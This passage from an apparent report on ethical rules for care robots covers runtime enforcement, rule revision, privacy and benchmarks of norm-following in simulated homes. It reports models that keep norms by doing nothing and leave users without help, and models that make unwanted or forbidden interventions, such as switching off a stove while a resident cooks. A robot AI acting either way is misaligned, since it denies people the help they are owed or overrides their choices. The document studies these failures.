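De Sanctis and colleagues also tried the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot. The robot showed an exercise and asked the user how to continue, as the rule required. The prototype couldn't yet enforce time limits, so it couldn't apply the one-minute rest or another rule's five-minute limit for waking a patient. The demonstration shows that the enforcer can control a real robot, but not how patients would respond over weeks of use.

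### Changing the rules while the robot is in use

People will notice problems such as the late lunch only after the robot has started work. With SLEEC@run.time, they can revise a rule, check the new model and upload it to the running system without rewriting the robot's own software. GSSI Robotics' *SLEEC@run.time* summarizes this process, in which a problem at any stage can prompt a revision.

Experts write the system's rules, while an administrator configures the software and reads its logs. In *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) state that the rules reflect shared norms, not individual preferences. Yet under one of the nine rules, the robot should not encourage a tired patient who prefers to exercise in silence. Each patient decides whether this exception applies to them, as with the waiting-room rule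 about letting blind people go first.

Ana and Ben could use the same arrangement. They would agree on a rule against interrupting calls, with an exception for anyone who has said interruptions are welcome. Ben could then change his answer every day without editing the rule.

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, draw a broader line. They want legal and safety requirements to stay fixed, and the people affected to negotiate and revise the choices that remain while the system is in use. Designers would specify in advance how the system collects and updates those choices. Their paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't show that such negotiation works. A care centre could start with something simpler:

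| Change | Who decides | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A patient now prefers silence | The patient | Nothing, if earlier checks covered both answers |
| A detector's threshold | The people affected, with an engineer | How often the robot makes each mistake |
| New detector software | An engineer | The same mistakes, and how long detection takes |
| A new exception to a shared rule | Representatives of everyone it affects | The whole set of rules, and the robot's design |
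| A safety or legal rule | The care provider, with clinical or legal advice | The same, plus an independent review |

The whole set of rules needs checking even if only one has changed, because a new exception can conflict with an unchanged rule. Many household changes need no new proof, but a detector update needs new measurements even though the rules have not changed.

It also matters when the rules change. Suppose the robot has postponed a lunch reminder and must give it within 30 minutes. If someone uploads new rules after 20 minutes, and the monitor restarts and loses its timer, the user may never get the reminder. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* presents a way to change requirements while keeping such intermediate results. On a prototype network of body sensors and a standard benchmark, it was more than five times as fast as restarting the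 monitors.

### Training the robot or enforcing rules from outside

Designers can also train a robot to follow its rules. Calinescu and colleagues recommend labelling training examples as compliant or non-compliant, such as meal reminders given or postponed in various situations. They also recommend enforcing the rules while the robot runs. A trained robot may handle cases that nobody listed, and it can plan ahead to avoid starting actions the enforcer would block. But it may need retraining when a rule changes, whereas an enforcer applies a new rule as soon as someone uploads it.

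Using both the trained robot and the enforcer gives much better protection only if they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose the trained robot always postpones the reminder when it recognises that the user is occupied. With the 90% detector, it still tries to interrupt 2.7 meals a month. If the enforcer uses the same detector, it also misclassifies the user as free at those meals and stops none of the interruptions. If it uses a separate detector that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, only 0.27 interruptions a month get through, or about one every four months.

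With two detectors, the robot needlessly postpones about 12 reminders a month instead of 6, because either detector can hold back a reminder. A single detector may be better for a patient who must eat on time.

*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third approach, building the exceptions into the robot's own task code. The code for opening the curtains would have a normal version, one that refuses and explains why, and one that warns a distressed user before opening them. The software selects the version that fits the current conditions. This should make it easier to fit each exception smoothly into the task, but a developer has to write a new version for each new exception. The paper describes the design but reports no tests of it.

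### Gaps in the rules and blocks that leave the robot stuck

An enforcer can't detect that a rule is missing. De Sanctis and colleagues classify a situation as ethically acceptable when no rule applies, because they assume the rule set is complete. If a patient starts crying during lunch and no rule covers this, the robot keeps serving and the log shows no violations. Staff should therefore also record when they step in and no rule applied, because those cases show where rules are missing.

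A rule can also stop a task without providing a way to continue. Under the published rule for starting a training session, if a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm with the door closed, the robot should ask whether it may leave the door open. But the rule's final exception is "unless permission was not asked", in which case the robot does nothing. Taken literally, this exception lets the robot ask for permission only if it has already asked, so the session never starts.

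The intended wording was probably "already asked", but the mistake remained after four interviews, and tests based on the rules couldn't reveal it. A simple trial with one patient in a warm room probably would have exposed it.

Whenever a rule blocks an action, the robot should therefore have something else it can do, a time limit and a person to call. It can ask again, suggest a cooler room or fetch a nurse after five minutes. Scarbro and colleagues suggest testing a robot before use to measure how often it gets stuck. The care centre could then estimate how many of these calls its staff should expect.

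### The privacy cost of following the rules

Rules that make a robot considerate can require intrusive sensing. To avoid waking a patient during REM sleep, the robot has to detect their sleep stage. In the rehabilitation scenario, a smartwatch tracks heart rate, activity and glucose, and a camera counts exercise repetitions. The watch sends its data only to the robot, which limits who can see it, but the robot still builds a detailed record of the patient's body and habits.

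| Purpose of the rule | What the robot has to know | A less intrusive source |
|---|---|---|
| Not waking someone in REM sleep | Sleep stage | A wake-up time the patient chooses |
| Offering a snack when glucose is low | Glucose level | Probably none that is as safe |
| Changing a meal for a distressed patient | Emotional state | The patient's own request |
| Not interrupting someone who is occupied | What they are doing | A "do not disturb" switch |

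People who write a rule should ask whether its benefit justifies the data it needs. Glucose readings can prevent a medical emergency, but tracking someone's sleep every night so the robot can wake them more gently is much harder to justify.

A switch also leads to mistakes, because people forget to use it. Suppose the user remembers to turn it on at 20 of the 27 meals when they are occupied, and always turns it off afterwards. The robot then wrongly interrupts them 7 times a month instead of about 3, but it never postpones a reminder needlessly. Some people would accept about four more interruptions a month to avoid having a camera at lunch.

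## Testing the robot's behaviour in simulated homes

Engineers can use a simulated home to find out what the robot will do when nobody has stated the rule, which neither a proof nor an enforcer can show. They can send it to Ben's study thousands of times without interrupting a real call. The crowd ratings described earlier test whether a model can judge an action in a picture, while a behavioural test measures whether the robot acts on that judgement when it has a job to do.

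### What a good test needs

Suppose the simulated Ben locks his door during calls. The robot can't interrupt him, so it passes whether it is considerate or not. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem in NormAct by requiring four things of every scene:

- The robot can see the evidence that makes the norm relevant.
- It can reach its goal either by keeping the norm or by breaking it.
- Keeping the norm requires different actions, so describing good manners earns nothing.
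- The scorers can decide separately whether it reached the goal and whether it kept the norm.

They also stored a sequence of actions for each scene that satisfies both scorers, which proves that success is possible.

Some tests don't meet the second requirement. *Assistance Without Interruption* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines how a robot can help someone silently, for example by bringing a knife before they cut a tomato. The software lets the robot act only alongside or between the person's steps, and keeps it away from objects and space the person needs. That suits research on which help is useful and when. But the robot never has a chance to interrupt anyone, so a perfect score wouldn't show that it can be trusted outside Ben's study.

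A test also needs scenes in which the right answer changes, so that a robot that never speaks can't do well. If Ben is on a call in half of the scenes and free in the rest, such a robot still scores 50%. It scores 0% if the test gives credit only for getting both versions of a scene right, the one where Ben is on a call and the one where he is free.

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores a robot's response to a smoke alarm according to what set it off. In the simulated house, the cause may be an overheating pan, a pan on fire, a resident's cooking or a faulty sensor. The robot has to switch off the stove and call the emergency services if there is a fire, but leave the stove on and call nobody if a resident is cooking.

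None of the six models got every smoke alarm case right. Astra, the best overall, switched off the stove within about half a second in both the fire and the cooking cases, before it had looked through a camera. About 15 seconds later, it identified the person cooking. If the test had included only real fires, switching off the stove so quickly would have seemed like a strength. Across all models and tasks, 42 of the 122 failed attempts included a forbidden intervention, while 16 lacked a required one.

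### Keeping a norm that nobody mentions

In NormAct's road-crossing task, the robot has to reach a bin on the other side. The broad reminder tells it to follow traffic rules, and the exact rule tells it to use the crosswalk. These are the averages over all 550 scenes and the three models:

| Guidance | Kept the norm | Kept the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Broad reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% |
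| Exact rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without guidance, the most common outcome was reaching the goal while breaking the norm, which happened in 779 of the 1,650 trials (47%).

The exact rule helped much more in some tasks than in others. Compliance with a norm against entering private bedrooms rose from 0.7% to 71.3%. When the goal was to eat some bread and the norm was to wash the bowl, compliance rose from 0% to 42.7%. But compliance with the crosswalk norm rose only from 37.3% to 38.7%.

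Zhao and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by cause. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of trials without guidance to 12.5% with the exact rule, while failures to balance the norm and the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. A person checked 120 of the model's labels and agreed with 81% of them, so these percentages indicate only the broad trend.

The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro several kinds of information about the same scenes:

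| What the model received | Reached the goal | Kept the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a large bank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A hint that a small model wrote from the picture | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A person's description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

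The description raised compliance by 45.5 points, while the general norms raised it by only 2.9. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the norm and had already chosen which facts mattered. One description even tells the model to consider whether it should enter the bedroom. The researchers also didn't check whether the general norms were relevant to each scene. The comparison is therefore good evidence that pointing out the right fact helps, but weaker evidence that general knowledge of norms doesn't.

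The small model's hints, which are closer to what a robot could produce by itself, were correct about the norm in 67.3% of scenes. When the small model didn't receive the picture, Gemini's joint success rate (keeping the norm and reaching the goal) fell from 46.0% to 15.8%.

### When a robot keeps the norm by doing nothing

In the task about avoiding interruptions, the robot is lost and has to ask someone for directions to a place to eat. Some people nearby are talking to each other, and another person is free. The exact rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7% but cut joint success from 56.0% to 42.7%.

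The scoring rule helps to explain this. The robot reaches the goal if it speaks to someone in the scene, and it breaks the norm only if it speaks to the wrong person. A robot that speaks to nobody therefore keeps the norm and misses the goal. Subtracting joint success from compliance shows how often the models kept the norm without reaching the goal:

| Outcome | No guidance | Broad reminder | Exact rule |
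|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the norm and reached the goal | 56.0% | 54.0% | 42.7% |
| Kept the norm but missed the goal | 12.7% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Broke the norm | 31.3% | 26.0% | 7.3% |

With the exact rule, the robot was polite but got no directions in half of the trials. In most of those trials it probably spoke to nobody. But a language model judges what the robot says in this task, so in some trials the robot may have spoken without getting credit for asking the way.

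The published results don't show what the robots did instead. Some may have waited for the conversation to end, since resting is one of the available actions. Each trial allows at most three rounds of planning, and the instructions tell the model to take a single step when in doubt, so a robot that did this could run out of rounds before it reached the free person.

The wording of the rule may also matter, because the rule forbids interrupting people who are talking but doesn't mention asking someone else. The small model learned from examples that could include that advice, and one suggests waiting or asking the person standing alone. With the small model's hints, Gemini's joint success on this task was 74.0%, but that is one model's result and the 42.7% is an average of three, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a household that writes "don't interrupt Ben's calls" should add what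 the robot should do with the message.

A passive robot can therefore score well on compliance. In a task about a friend's belongings, the robot complies with the norm if it takes nothing. The exact rule brought compliance on that task to 100%, but joint success was only 59.3%. But a robot that does nothing breaks the norm about washing the bowl, so the overall compliance figure of 63.8% mixes tasks that reward inaction with tasks that penalise it. Joint success is easier to interpret. A test of interruptions should also report how often the robot didn't speak to anyone.

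### Following house rules in a simulated week

LUDIUS, the source of Ana's tea errand, tests longer interactions in which residents respond to the robot. Kim and colleagues wrote 750 scored episodes covering six simulated weeks. Three weeks test a wide range of social skills in different households. The other three focus on situations with several people, safety, and the customs of a family celebrating Seollal.

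The robot receives the house rules and can search its memories of earlier days. Most episodes last two to four simulated minutes. Where possible, a program scores the outcome directly, for example by checking whether Margaret is holding her own bowl at the end. A language model is used to judge what the robot says, and its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three people on 46 of 50 sample items.

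Here are the pass rates of the seven proprietary models:

| Model | All 750 episodes | Family customs | Several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 85% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 87% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3% | 82% | 71% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0% | 77% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9% | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 37% | 13% |

All seven did worst in the week with several people. In the three general households, the best model from each of six companies scored an average of 87.4% on remembering people's preferences, but 66.1% on working out what each person knew or believed. For example, a robot might remember that Ana moved Ben's umbrella without realising that Ben would look for it in the old place.

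The scores also depend on the software around the model, so testing the language model alone is a poor guide to how the finished robot will behave. GPT-4o often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak, so the residents heard nothing. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol better organised commands, its average in the three general households rose from 46.2% to 67.0%. Adding a searchable memory and better instructions raised it to 79.5%.

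Knowing a rule didn't guarantee success. In one episode, Emma wants something filling before an exam. The family doesn't eat seaweed soup before exams, and Grandma has said that everyone may now share the rice cakes that had been reserved for the ceremony. Kim and colleagues compare four runs that passed with four that failed. The robot avoided the soup in all eight, but in the failed runs it never gave Emma the rice cakes. In two of those runs, it was still saving them for the ceremony. A robot that kept waiting outside Ben's study after he had said interruptions were welcome would make the same mistake.

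Poor timing caused other failures. In the three general households, the six newer proprietary models were sometimes wrong about whether the robot should step in without being asked. In about 40% of those cases, the robot offered unwanted help or joined a conversation that didn't include it. For example, with most of the six models, the robot brought Emily a cup while she was reading.

### What happens when the house rules are reversed

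A robot that serves elders first may be following the house rule, or it may be repeating a custom it learned during training. To tell which, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes. For example, the robot had to serve children before elders and hand things to an elder with one hand instead of two.

The seven proprietary models passed 56 of 57 episodes under the reversed rules after passing them under the original rules. The one failure was by Gemini 4 Argon, which used up its allowance of calls by repeatedly searching its memory, so the failure doesn't show that it preferred the original custom.

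This is strong evidence that the models were following the stated rules in these episodes. If they had relied on habit, they would have kept serving elders first and failed. But the test covers only cases that a model had already passed, and only one of those came from GPT-4o. It also doesn't show that a model can discover a rule nobody has stated.

The result seems to conflict with the finding by Han and colleagues that models usually chose the wrong action when a stated priority went against their default. The kind of instruction may explain part of the difference, because "serve children first" names the action, whereas "put privacy first" leaves the model to work out which action protects privacy. The models also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

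### Why the two sets of scores can't be compared directly

It is tempting to read the results of NormAct and LUDIUS as progress from about 51% in June 2026 to 87% in November. But the two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro | Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, plus GPT-4o |
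| Guidance | None, a broad reminder or the exact rule | House rules and memories of earlier days |
| Interaction | At most three rounds of planning | Usually 30 to 90 commands, with residents who respond |
| Nearest equivalent scores | 50.6% joint success with the exact rule, averaged over three models | 87% on family customs, for the two best models |

The newer models may well be better at following norms, but the extra guidance and time could also explain much of the gap. Separating these causes would require running the same models on both tests. The 24.7% compliance without guidance is even less comparable, because it measures whether a model notices an unstated norm.

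### Learning a rule from other people's reactions

A household may have rules that nobody remembers to tell the robot. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a newcomer can learn such rules by watching what people do and which actions bring disapproval. The simulation is a simple grid representing one of ten public places, such as a café or a library. It has 50 arbitrary norms, so a model can't rely on familiar manners. One norm requires everyone to leave by the left door, and another allows people to move only on even-numbered turns.

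The newcomer spends 200 steps among other simulated people. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red cross that everyone can see for one step. The newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is, then has to complete new tasks without changing that belief. The shortest route always breaks the norm.

| Newcomer | Completed the task without breaking the norm |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
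| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human attempt for each norm | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than obeying it. The human score shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how well they do on average, because the researchers counted only the best attempt at each of the 25 norms. Fifty people tried two norms each.

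The models learned mostly from their own mistakes, less from seeing someone else get a red cross, and hardly anything from seeing people behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that it had to keep away from members of other groups. It saw other people break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped it only after getting a red cross itself.

A household robot that learned this way might have to interrupt Ben before it understood that it shouldn't, even if it had often seen Ana wait for his calls to end. Training may not fix this easily. A small model that Li and colleagues trained on related norms improved from 0% to 13.7% but still learned almost nothing from watching others.

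These figures don't predict how well a robot would learn Ben's rules. Real norms usually have reasons that a model can guess, which should make them easier to learn. But the simulated norms never change, and every violation brings an immediate, clear signal, whereas Ben might only frown, or mention the interruption later at dinner.

### The limits of simulated homes

People and language models write the scenes in advance, so the tests cover only situations that somebody thought of. Kim and colleagues also designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, while a real family might accept several. Before each episode, the researchers give the robot a correct history, whatever it did earlier, so offending Ben on Monday has no effect on Tuesday's episode.

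The Seollal week covers one family's customs. Reversing its rules shows that models can follow different instructions, but not that they would understand another family.

Results from one house may not carry over to another either. ElMallah and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B in ten other homes, where it passed 42.0% of 174 tests, compared with the 60.3% expected from its results in the original house. In seven of the eight of these homes that had a cooking test, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking, which it hadn't done in its main runs in the original house.

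Simulated residents may be easier to deal with than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave most of their information at once. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting. This made the assistant look more successful than it was with real people.

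A related study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulations were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Neither study involved robots, but a robot that practised on equally patient simulated residents could look better than it is.

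LUDIUS limits this problem by scripting most reactions. In runs with two leading models, 84% of the residents' reactions came from the script, and model-generated reactions changed the result in only 6 of 1,500 episodes. Scripting makes the scores more stable, but real people may react differently from the script.

None of these benchmarks measures fine timing. In LUDIUS and HomeLoop, the clock stops while the model thinks, so a robot that takes a minute to decide looks as prompt as one that takes a second. In HomeLoop, the median thinking time before a model intervened ranged from 5 seconds for Astra to 89 seconds for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. When ElMallah and colleagues added the delays back without changing the robots' actions, only one result changed. A short delay may do little harm when a pan is heating slowly, but a pause in Ben's conversation could be over in two seconds.

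*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests timing more directly, using video. Its system, ProAgent, receives new observations five times a second and has to respond within the right period. When ProAgent was given only its general role, it made 0.18 unwanted responses a minute, compared with 7.65 for a system that was almost as good at responding at the right moments. That is still about 11 an hour, which would be too many in a home. The rate on an ordinary evening may be quite different, though, because the test videos contain events that call for a response.

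### What a field trial should measure

A trial in real homes should measure mistakes in both directions and what they cost the people who live there. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that bad experiences with care robots often have less to do with raw accuracy than with frustration, interruption or feeling monitored. For Ana and Ben's robot, a trial could record:

| What to measure | How to measure it |
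|---|---|
| Wrong interruptions | Number per 100 calls, since Ben has more calls on some days than others |
| Missed and late messages | Number per 100 messages, and how long each one waited |
| Timing | Seconds between the end of a call and the robot's first words |
| Reaction to a refusal | How often the robot stops and leaves when someone says no |
| Perception | How often its reading of "on a call" matches Ben's phone log |
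| Burden | How often people ignore or mute it, and how frustrated or watched they feel |

The perception measure helps engineers find the cause of a mistake. If the robot classified Ben as free, it needs better sensing. If it detected that he was on a call and spoke anyway, the fault is in its preferences, its rules or the software that applies them.

Short trials reveal little about rare mistakes. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), a robot spent about four days in each of eight homes, taking a picture before each reminder to check that the moment was suitable. If each home had three calls a day, a similar trial would cover 96 calls. A robot that interrupts 3% of calls would have about a 5% chance of interrupting none of them. If Ben has 60 calls a month, that robot would interrupt about two of them.

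The trial should also last long enough for the novelty to wear off and include a simpler robot for comparison, such as one that relies on a "do not disturb" switch. Some households should start with the simpler robot and others with the more complex one, so that growing familiarity doesn't favour either. To test the smoke warning, the researchers need to stage fire drills while Ben is on a call.

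People should be able to stop the trial at any time, which Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also associate with greater acceptance. The results should include households that leave early, and the researchers should ask them why they left. The robot may have bothered those households most, in which case averaging only the households that finished would make it look better than it was.
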